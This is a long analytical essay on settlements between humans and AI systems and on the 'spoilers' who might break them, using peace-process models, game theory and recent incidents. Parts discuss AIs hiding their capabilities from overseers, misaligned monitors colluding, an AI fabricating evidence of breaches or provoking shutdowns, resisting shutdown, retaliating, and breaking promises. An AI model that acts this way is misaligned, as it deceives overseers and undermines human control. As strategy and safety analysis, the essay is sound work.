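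A state might also break a settlement because of rivalry with other states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could impose its will on every other state. They expect states to threaten or carry out sabotage to prevent this. If so, a state might destroy a data centre to hold back a rival, along with machines that the settlement had promised to an AI. Stedman's definition wouldn't cover the attacking state, because it wasn't trying to undermine the peace, but the AI's loss would be the same.

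States already attack data centres in ordinary wars. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Those buildings housed Yandex's supercomputers, which ran on American chips that Russia can't easily replace. Amazon could not recover data that customers had kept only at two of its damaged sites, but most customers had backups elsewhere. An AI with copies in several countries would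 probably survive such an attack too, but with less computing power.

A state could also train a rival system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper proposes halting dangerous AI development, but a settlement that limited new training would give anyone who kept training the same chance to catch up. Since Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, the six-month estimate suggests that a country can stay near the front with a small share.

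Many important actors might stay outside a settlement with an AI, as many did with a recent and much milder agreement. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either. Amazon, Oracle and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are also not among the signatories named in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Of the five companies that owned 71 per cent of AI computing power, only Microsoft signed. Epoch AI estimates that three of the non-signatories, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, used slightly more than half of the computing power of the five leading laboratories.

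Declining to sign a safety declaration doesn't make anyone a spoiler, and new signatories can still join. The declaration could also hinder a settlement. Stanciuc reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, and an AI might demand a guarantee that nobody would use them on it.

A state that signed a settlement and then seized the AI's property would be an inside spoiler. Most such states would probably be greedy spoilers, and would back down if they stood to lose more. A government determined to have sole control of the most powerful AI would be a total spoiler, and its army would make it dangerous. Only other states could plausibly enforce a settlement against such a government, and they would have rival AI projects.

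### An armed or activist group

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate alight. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. He had written about AI and "our impending extinction", according to court documents cited by Fortune (2026). Gunfire hit the house a few days later (Barr (2026), *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*). In September attackers in Montreal ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins (2026), *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). They hit the offices of two organisations, including the research institute Mila (Darth Sahara (2026), *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»*). Mila was attacked even though its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a moderate and one of the best-known advocates of caution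 about AI.

None of these people attacked a settlement, since none existed. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found that physical sabotage of data centres was the most common online threat, and that anger over jobs, the environment and quality of life drove much of the opposition to AI. Most opponents aren't violent. In November several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam, according to Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). By Stedman's definition, people who only occupy a building site are not spoilers, even if they delay computing power promised to an AI.

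A small group can damage a building with little money, but training a leading AI is far beyond its means. It could instead download an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of these about four months behind the leading closed models overall, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Users can also remove the models' safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. A small group might therefore have an AI less than a year out of date, though the people defending against it would have newer ones.

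The settlement would face a separate problem if the AI's own weights were open to download. Anyone with enough chips could then retrain a copy, so no government could honestly promise that nobody would.

An armed group would normally be an outside spoiler. If it wanted to destroy all advanced AI, it would also be a total spoiler, because no lesser concession would satisfy it. A group fighting over jobs or a local water supply would have limited aims. Both kinds of group would be too weak to defeat the AI. Like the extremists in Kydd and Walter's model, they would do the most damage by convincing the AI that governments had let them attack.

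### When a defector means well

A group might also break the deal because it sincerely thinks this would help everyone, unlike the defectors described so far, who wanted something for themselves or hated the deal. Suppose several groups each want what is best for humanity, and any of them can end the settlement alone. Their estimates of whether ending it would do good will differ. If ending it would really do harm, most groups will leave it in place, but one group that badly overestimates the benefits is enough to end it.

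Among many independent actors, the one that most overestimates the benefits of an action is the most likely to take it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Adding actors raises the danger even if each new one is as careful as the rest.

As an invented example, suppose a breach would do 2 units of harm, and each group's estimate of that harm has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group has about a 2.3 per cent chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. Among 20 groups that judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 37 per cent. If a breach needed the support of a majority of the 20, the chance of one would be practically zero.

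Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise a group in this position to treat the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong. This is sensible if the others have thought about the question and aren't just afraid to go first. The unilateralist's curse is also a problem only if breaking the settlement would be a mistake. If the AI were secretly preparing to seize power, humanity would be better off with many groups able to act alone.

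*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about a ban on building superintelligence. It argues that a government that understood the danger would not break the ban, because its own people would die too, so any defector must have misjudged the odds. This argument is less reassuring for a settlement with an AI, because a government might correctly calculate that it would gain from seizing the AI's resources while other countries suffered most of the AI's reaction. Better evidence would not stop such a government, though it could change the mind of one that had miscalculated.

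### How soon would someone break the deal?

Even if each actor poses only a small risk, the combined risk can be large. Suppose 20 actors could each break the settlement, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 keep it for a year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 33 per cent in a year and 98 per cent over ten years. If the first breach ended the settlement, it would last about three years on average. For the settlement to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, each actor's yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent.

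Nobody has data from which to estimate the 2 per cent, but it's possible to see which assumptions matter.

| Actors | Chance of a breach in one year | Chance over ten years | Average time to first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent actors, 2% each | 33% | 98% | 3 years |
| 20 actors, with a crisis one year in ten | 18% | 87% | 5 years |
| 20 actors who always act together, 2% | 2% | 18% | 50 years |
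| 5 independent actors, 2% each | 10% | 64% | 10 years |
| 19 careful actors at 0.1%, one reckless at 20% | 22% | 91% | 5 years |

In the row with crises, each actor has a 0.5 per cent chance of a breach in a calm year and a 15.5 per cent chance in a crisis year, such as one with a war or a frightening accident. The average is still 2 per cent a year. Fewer years have any breach, but a crisis year has about three on average. An AI might then mistake several separate breaches for a decision by humanity as a whole.

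Real laboratories and governments would be only partly independent of each other. They react to the same news and copy each other, and a breach by one could push its competitors to follow. Few laboratories have enough chips to train a leading model, so the row with five actors is probably closest to the present for breaches that require doing so, although each of those breaches would be unusually serious. Far more than 20 groups could attack a building. The last row shows why averages can mislead, since 19 careful actors offer little protection from a reckless one.

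These figures all assume that any breach ends the settlement, which was not true in Northern Ireland. If only one breach in ten ended it, a settlement with 20 independent actors would last about 25 years on average instead of three.

### Could one new AI system decide everything?

The comparison with peace processes is weakest when a defector trains a rival AI. A bomb rarely decides a war, so a splinter group like the Real IRA can break an agreement only if larger parties then abandon it. A sufficiently capable rival AI might defeat both sides by itself, whether or not they still trusted each other.

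If so, trust between the main parties would no longer be enough. In the earlier bargaining example, a kept deal is worth $50 to each side and war is worth $30. Suppose the AI is certain that most humans are sincere, but a rogue laboratory's project has some chance of leaving the AI with nothing. Once that chance exceeds 40 per cent, the deal is worth less than $30 to the AI (60 per cent of $50), and it would do better to fight, provided fighting would stop the project.

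The current state of the AI industry gives some reason to doubt that one system would have such power. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only months, so even large advances have not stayed exclusive for long. A secret project with 1 per cent of a laboratory's chips would also face opponents with far more chips. But Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AIs doing AI research produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If progress became that fast, a four-month lead might make catching up impossible.

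The analogy with peace-process spoilers therefore holds fairly well for attacks on data centres and for withheld payments, which hurt the AI without settling who wins, but much less well for a laboratory or state training a new system. The nearest precedent is Rwanda, where extremists destroyed a settlement largely by force. They had followers inside the army and the government, whereas an AI project might need only a few hundred staff and a large number of chips.

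### When the AI side splits

The AI side would have factions too. Copies of a single model start with identical weights, which may make them more united than a guerrilla army. But developers retrain models, customers give them different instructions, and other companies build systems that never agreed to the settlement. A human defector who retrained a copy of the AI that made the settlement would also create a splinter faction on the AI's side.

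Mohseni models competition between AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones leave them nothing. Monitors catch some misaligned variants and take part of their resources. Misaligned variants spread if, on average, they lose a smaller share to monitors than aligned variants leave to humans.

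Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10 per cent of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 15 per cent of what they have, the expected loss is 7.5 per cent. That is less than aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants spread. If the monitors take 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 20 per cent and the misaligned variants die out.

The second result can reverse if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. With these figures, misaligned variants take over if they start as more than half of the population and disappear if they start as less than half.

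The model assumes that variants which keep more resources spread faster. Developers and customers now largely decide which AI models people copy, and they can retire one that behaves badly, which Mohseni counts as a sanction. Both controls would weaken if a settlement gave AIs their own money and a right not to be deleted, because a variant could then pay for its own copies and its developer could no longer simply retire it.

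## How would an AI respond to a breach by one human group?

After a breach, an AI would face the same problem as the government in Kydd and Walter's trust model. It would know that one laboratory or state had broken the settlement, but would have to judge whether the rest of the human side had ordered, tolerated or opposed the breach. Nobody has tested how an AI would make this judgment, so applying the model to an AI is an inference.

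### What punishing the defector would show

In the earlier example, one successful attack lowered trust in strong moderates from 0.7 to 0.37, and the observer needed trust above 0.5 to keep the agreement. Suppose the AI is now that observer, and the human side then punishes the defector. A committed human side might do so with probability 0.9. An uncommitted one might do so with probability 0.3, because it sometimes wants to look committed. Bayes' rule gives:

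new trust = (0.37 × 0.9) ÷ (0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.3) ≈ 0.64

The AI therefore keeps the settlement. If it sees no punishment, its trust falls to 0.08.

An uncommitted side may have ordered the breach or merely let it happen. Suppose the AI thinks the side is twice as likely to have let it happen as to have ordered it. If a side that let it happen would punish the defector with probability 0.4, and a side that ordered it would do so with probability 0.1, the overall probability that an uncommitted side punishes the defector is the same 0.3.

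| Human side's attitude to the breach | Before any response | After punishment | After no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed it | 37% | 64% | 8% |
| Tolerated it | 42% | 32% | 53% |
| Ordered it | 21% | 4% | 40% |

(The last column adds to 101 because of rounding.) Punishment makes it look very unlikely that the government ordered the breach, but it is much weaker evidence that the government didn't tolerate it. A government that had ignored a secret project for a year might still prosecute the laboratory once the AI found out. To rule out toleration, the AI would need to know what the government did beforehand, such as whether it inspected the laboratory or acted on warnings.

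Speed matters because an uncommitted side is likely to act only under pressure. Suppose a committed side has a 60 per cent chance of punishing the defector within a month and a 30 per cent chance of doing so later, while an uncommitted side has chances of 10 and 20 per cent. Punishment in the first month raises trust to 0.78. If the month passes without it, trust drops to 0.21, and a later punishment raises it only to 0.47, which is too low to save the settlement.

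A punishment also has to be visible to the AI. If the AI expects to hear about only half of all punishments and hears nothing, its trust falls to 0.28, even if the government has secretly jailed the laboratory's director. Governments might well prefer secrecy, since a trial could expose sensitive military or commercial information.

### Would an AI judge better than governments have?

An AI might make fewer mistakes than a frightened electorate. It would have learned from a great deal of writing about human politics, so it should know that companies sometimes defy their governments. It also wouldn't face voters after an attack. Even fairly old models can reason about what people believe. Salib and Goldstein (2026) cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched or beat humans on most tests of this ability.

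An AI that understood human politics might still not be reassured. Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law, police and courts would help a company shut down an AI that resisted. The company would benefit from the shutdown, but the AI would have reason to retaliate against anyone it expected to side with the company, possibly everyone. This is Fearon and Laitin's spiral, in which a whole group suffers for what one member did, and here the AI would have good grounds for blaming the group. It could treat the company as a lone defector only if the law changed so that police would arrest the managers instead of helping them.

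Goldstein argues that humans and AIs may have "very different epistemologies", meaning that they use different tools to make predictions and analyse the same data differently. He is concerned with disagreements about who would win a war, but the two sides could also disagree about what a breach meant. He notes that AIs may make decisions in nanoseconds, so an AI might see a three-week investigation as stalling even if that was fast for a human prosecutor.

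A larger difficulty is that humans control much of what the AI sees and remembers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* concludes that an AI could quite reasonably distrust what people tell it, particularly because researchers routinely test models in invented situations. It criticises one experiment in Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" study, in which researchers put a model in a situation much like a deal and did not follow through even when the model confessed. Even the deal that researchers honoured with Claude 3 Opus came with false statements about how Anthropic trains its models, although Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the real situation when Claude asked for more information.

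If humans can fake a breach in a test, they can also fake a punishment. In the running example, an uncommitted side actually punishes the defector 30 per cent of the time. If it also faked a punishment in about a third of the remaining cases, a report of punishment could no longer raise the AI's trust above 0.5. The AI would then need evidence that an uncommitted government could not easily fake.

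How hard it is to fake a defector's punishment depends on how much contact the AI has with the outside world. Nardo (2025), in the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, agreed with a reader that an AI can't easily tell whether a laboratory is faking its environment. Nardo thinks the problem is worst for an AI that handles only filtered text and much smaller for one with free access to the internet, since a video call is harder to fake than an email. Another commenter replied that such freedom also makes the AI harder for humans to monitor. So an AI that could check for itself that a defector had gone to prison would probably also be hard for humans to control.

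The habit of testing AIs might help protect a settlement. Pretending to break a promise is an obvious way to find out whether an AI would retaliate, so an AI that suspected a test might hold back after a real breach. But it would then also discount any apology or trial that followed, and it might still believe it was being tested when a second laboratory broke the settlement.

### When the AI makes the accusation

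If the AI reported a breach that nobody else had seen, humans would struggle to tell whether the report was true. Goldstein thinks bluffs about strength may work unusually well between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. False accusations could similarly succeed because few people could check a claim that a laboratory had secretly altered an AI's goals.

The easiest method would be to exaggerate, for example by describing a routine software update as forbidden retraining and asking for compensation. An AI could also provoke a breach by behaving alarmingly while staying within the terms, until nervous laboratory staff switched it off. An AI that ran a company's computer security could fabricate the records of a secret training run. Governments have done similar things. In August 1939 German agents staged an attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Hitler cited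 border incidents when he invaded Poland the next day. AI systems have shown some of the necessary skill, at least in games. Salib and Goldstein mention CICERO, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by drawing people into alliances that it later breaks.

The possibility of faked breaches would help real defectors. A laboratory caught retraining the AI could claim that the AI had invented the evidence, and a government worried about manipulation might believe the laboratory. An AI that still needed human cooperation would therefore have a strong reason not to lie about breaches, because one exposed lie would cast doubt on every true complaint it made afterwards.

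### If the AI is weaker than humanity, or about equal

How the AI acts on its conclusion depends on how much power it has. Humans can reliably control the weakest systems, whatever those systems want, so a weak AI may have to tolerate a breach even if it is sure that the whole human side was behind it.

An AI's silence after a breach shouldn't reassure anyone. In a model by Mohseni, humans would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable. If such AIs aren't too common and the disadvantage of hiding is small enough, all of them hide their ability, including those that share human goals. A breach would probably strengthen the motive to hide, because the AI would have learned what can happen to a system that humans think they can safely cheat.

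The AI's weakness may also be temporary. Humans, as the declining side, might then prefer to fight early, and Goldstein points out that the rising side may anticipate this and strike first. An unpunished breach would worsen both sides' fears, because humans would know that the AI had a grievance and would soon be able to act on it. The danger is greatest if the AI's power grows suddenly, because the parties then have no time to adjust the settlement's terms.

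An AI faces a dilemma when the two sides are about equally powerful. If it ignored a breach, other laboratories would learn that they could break the settlement with little consequence. If it ended the settlement, it would lose all the benefits it was getting from the people who had kept their word. A middle course is to punish only the defector, for example by refusing to work for that company or by buying computing power from its competitors. This works when the defector is easy to replace, but the AI would have to tolerate more from a company that was the only maker of a chip it needed.

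Limited violence would be much riskier. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that killed a single chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from a wider coalition of humans, so either side has reason to make any attack decisive. Goldstein adds that human enemies often limit their wars by recognising the same stopping points, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would share few such stopping points. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

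Spoilers could also push an AI of roughly equal strength towards war without changing its opinion of anyone's sincerity. In Salib and Goldstein's model of repeated trade, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and ends all trade. Trade becomes the better choice after 1,667 exchanges. Their simple version leaves out the chance that trade will break off. If every exchange carries the same small risk of being the last, trade is worth more than an attack only if the AI expects at least 1,667 exchanges. At one exchange a week, the peace would have to last 32 years on average. If it lasted only about three years, like the earlier settlement with 20 independent actors, the AI would need about eleven exchanges a week. These results are only illustrative, as are the payoffs they use, but they suggest that frequent trade would make a settlement much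 harder for spoilers to break.

### If the AI is much stronger

A much stronger AI could ignore a breach that did it no real harm, or use it as a pretext to end a deal it no longer needed. A pretext is useful only while the opinions of others still matter, such as other AIs or humans who might resist, so an overwhelmingly strong AI wouldn't need one.

The United States did something similar to the Dakota. In August 1862 four young Dakota men killed five settlers in Minnesota, and a war followed that many Dakota opposed. Early the next year Congress annulled its treaties with all four bands and ordered the Dakota removed from the state, including many who had taken no part in the war. The government wanted the land and no longer had much to fear from the Dakota.

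Mohseni concludes that an AI that cares nothing for humans would leave them better off than they were before AI only if they had enough leverage. That leverage can come from the share of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation and from the damage that humans could do to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that humans need 20 per cent of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI would lose 15 per cent of its output without them, and they could destroy another 10 per cent, their leverage is 25 per cent, which is enough. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive and humans can do no more damage than before, the 10 per cent shrinks to 1. With the 15 per cent unchanged, their leverage falls to 16 per cent, which is too little.

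Humans without leverage would keep good terms only if the AI cared about their welfare, and it might have to care a great deal. If its own goals could always use more resources, each unit it left to humans would set those goals back further as it grew more capable. The weight it had to give human welfare would therefore approach the maximum. An AI whose goals were easy to satisfy wouldn't need to care so much, and Mohseni grants that an AI that wanted nothing humans have could leave them alone. Mohseni also assumes, without proof, that more capable AIs will depend less on humans. That seems likely if AIs come to run the factories and power stations that supply them, but nobody knows how soon that would happen.

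### Would an AI keep the deal anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a superintelligence would break its promises whatever humans did. If they are right, human spoilers would make no difference. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they consider a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI offers humans a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence.

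Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that the AI would have no sense of honour. They think humans sometimes keep promises even when cheating would benefit them because evolution took a shortcut. A good reputation is valuable in the long run, but evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct that applied only when reputation was at stake. They see little reason to expect AI training to take the same shortcut. Even if training did produce some preference about promises, they argue, a superintelligence would probably satisfy it in a way that didn't benefit humans.

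Yudkowsky and Soares also think the AI would have no practical reason to keep its side of a deal, because nobody could punish a superintelligence for cheating. Two AIs that could read each other's code might solve this problem, because each could refuse to cooperate unless it could prove that the other would cooperate too. Humans can't read an AI's mind in this way, so they couldn't tell a binding commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone offered a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should buy only if at least 80 per cent sure that the car works, and a clever dealer who spots a gullible customer will bring out the broken cars.

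They accept that a weaker AI might keep its word, but they don't think it could bind the smarter system it became. They also insist that humans shouldn't be the first to break a deal and that researchers shouldn't make AIs promises they don't mean to keep.

People who favour deals mostly accept that their case doesn't extend to an AI that could easily overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably do so. Redwood Research doubts that any deal would help much against an AI with a very good chance of taking over, and Nardo has in mind systems a generation or two beyond those of 2025. Salib and Goldstein rely on the value of future trade rather than on honour. Several of the deals that Redwood Research suggests buy things a weak AI could deliver straight away, such as evidence of its own misalignment, so nobody would have to trust a superintelligence to keep promises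 it made when it was weaker.

The main disagreement is about how long humans will have something that AIs need. Salib and Goldstein expect moderately powerful AIs to dominate the short and medium term. They also think human work could stay valuable long after AIs are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. An AI with limited time gains by leaving humans the tasks at which its own lead is smallest. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans would add something, not that their contribution would be worth more than the resources needed to support them. An AI would still lose by supporting someone who adds 2 per cent to its output but needs 20 per cent of the resources. This seems right, and it means trade can protect humans only for a limited time.

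Experiments on existing models give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about honour. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models public promises to keep in one-off games. The models broke them in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually without any sign in their written reasoning that they noticed. This is a harsh test, because the researchers had chosen the promises and breaking them carried no extra penalty.

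Repeated play reduced broken commitments in some settings but not in others. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a GPT model broke 97 per cent of its commitments in the first round of a game about contributing to a common fund, but only 5 per cent in the tenth. It may have improved partly by promising less. A Llama model broke about 98 per cent of its commitments throughout a game about splitting a restaurant bill. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents sent the money or goods they had promised in ordinary emails only 31.5 per cent of the time.

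The agents were playing for game payoffs or simulated earnings, and none had its existence at stake, so the results can't show whether an AI would keep a deal that protected it. They suggest that humans shouldn't rely on an AI's promise alone.

Human spoilers therefore matter most while an AI is strong enough to do serious damage and still needs something that humans supply. That period could last decades if human work keeps its value. If it lasts only a few months, the AI might stop needing humans before a government could bring even one defector to trial, and the verdict would then no longer affect how the AI responded to the breach.

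## Which safeguards against spoilers would work in a deal with an AI?

Peace processes have relied on a handful of safeguards against spoilers, and each has a rough equivalent for a settlement with an AI. The most detailed models for these equivalents come from proposals for agreements among humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would have states stop anyone from building it. An earlier MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), surveys ways for states to check on each other's AI work.

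Neither document describes a deal with an AI. In the draft treaty, AI is something the parties control, and the most powerful systems would be illegal. Applying these ideas to a settlement in which an AI is a party is therefore an inference.

### Terms that isolate a faction's breach

In Northern Ireland, the governments excluded parties from the talks for violence by their own armed allies, but not for violence by splinter groups. A settlement with an AI could similarly count a laboratory's breach against that laboratory alone, unless its government had ordered the breach or failed to act within a fixed time after learning of it. Until that deadline passed, the AI would have to keep its side of the deal with everyone else.

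The draft treaty has short deadlines of this kind. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough to persuade other states to wait for a ruling before using force.

Five days could still be too long for an AI that a laboratory can delete in an afternoon. The parties could make deletion reversible by storing backups of the AI's weights in several countries. But every backup is another copy that someone could steal, and the backups would make it harder for humans to get rid of the AI if it later attacked them.

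The parties could also agree in advance on how large a response each breach allows. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish "price lists" for attacks. In Goldstein's version, each human city might have a matching computing cluster, which the AI would expect to lose if it attacked the city. A settlement could extend the list to smaller breaches, such as a missed payment or an unauthorised copy.

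Under such terms, a government could break its word by quietly encouraging a laboratory to retrain the AI, then denounce the laboratory and claim the protection meant for innocent governments. The terms would also matter less if governments took over the leading laboratories, because nearly every serious breach would then be a breach by a government. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be involved in major future AI projects.

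### An investigator that both sides believe

Northern Ireland's Independent Monitoring Commission named the organisation behind each attack. An equivalent body for an AI settlement would have to find out what had happened inside a data centre and then who had ordered it.

Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey are for checking what happened inside a data centre. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They might be able to verify where future chips are by timing the chips' replies to servers around the world, although anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. To learn what the chips were doing, inspectors could require a log of all jobs and rerun a sample of them on machines that both sides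 trusted. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips so the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run.

Another method that Scher and Thiergart describe might matter more to an AI than to a state. Secure hardware could confirm that the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses, without revealing the model. An AI could use the same technique to check that nobody had retrained the version in use. They warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-funded state, and that the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of further research.

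They expect more from interviews and whistleblowers, who could also help establish who gave the order. A log that proves a training run took place can't show whether a minister knew about it. The draft treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped people from reporting violations, and its parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

An investigator would struggle to decide how much to tell the AI. Under the draft treaty, governments would list the location and size of every large chip cluster and update the list at least every 90 days, and the United States and China would see all of it. An AI with the same list would know where to attack most of the world's computing power, but without it the AI would have to take humans' word for what the inspectors had found. The inspectorate could instead answer narrow questions, such as whether any unregistered training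 run was under way. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI trusted by both sides might one day do such checks without exposing secrets, but this depends on progress in AI that is not guaranteed.

### A duty to police one's own side

In-group policing would require governments to act against laboratories on their territory, and the AI to act against any of its own variants that broke the terms. Under the draft treaty, a state that violates the terms might have to accept extra monitoring, then give up AI hardware, then face sanctions and finally force.

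Mild penalties can deter better than severe ones because officials are more willing to impose them. Suppose closing a laboratory would cost its owners 100, but officials who caught it cheating would close it only 10 per cent of the time. The expected penalty is 10. A fine and a temporary loss of chips might together cost the owners only 30, but if officials would impose them 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 24.

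Offenders also need a way to regain what they lost. Sinn Féin returned to the talks after about a month, and a laboratory could similarly recover its chips in stages as it passed inspections. A company that expects to be ruined whatever it does has no reason to stop breaking the settlement or to hand over evidence.

This safeguard is weakest when a government depends on the offender. If the laboratory supplies the country's army, ministers may investigate slowly and settle for a small fine. Strict governments would also worry about falling behind countries that policed their laboratories less.

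### The antitrust obstacle

Laboratories might try to restrain each other without waiting for governments, but a 2026 lawsuit showed that this carries legal risks in the United States. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay to slow down together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies could begin without one.

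Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and object only to collective restraint. A settlement with an AI would need collective restraint, because if only one company kept its promises, it could lose customers to the others.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. An engineers' society once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Punishing a defector could be riskier still. If laboratories agreed to stop selling computing power to a company that had broken a settlement, their agreement would resemble a boycott that the Supreme Court ruled against in 1941. In that case, a guild of American dress designers had spent the 1930s refusing to supply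 shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and it ran its own tribunals to enforce the boycott.

A group of senators tried to get around the problem by adding a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes how another bill would help by protecting legitimate cooperation on security risks. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would be useful.

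The companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Their suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on training would protect today's leaders from newcomers even if it made no one safer.

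Governments could avoid most of the difficulty by writing the settlement's terms into law, so that companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a pact with their competitors. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation, but President Trump has rejected calls for it.

### Chips instead of guns

Disarmament limits what a spoiler can do, whatever its motives. Anyone who wants to train a rival AI needs chips, much as an armed faction needs guns, and the draft treaty shows how states might control the chips.

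It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A settlement with an AI could use the same system to enforce a different rule, such as a ban on retraining the AI or on building a rival to it.

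An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. If researchers kept finding more efficient methods, the cluster would need less time to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the cluster could match the result of a two-year run in less than three months.

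They would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But AI systems now do a growing share of this research, so inspectors who monitored only people would miss some of it.

Covert projects are the most serious practical objection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The draft treaty allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, but only if its Executive Council agrees unanimously. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and an AI in a similar agreement would have to rely on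 whatever the two governments chose to share.

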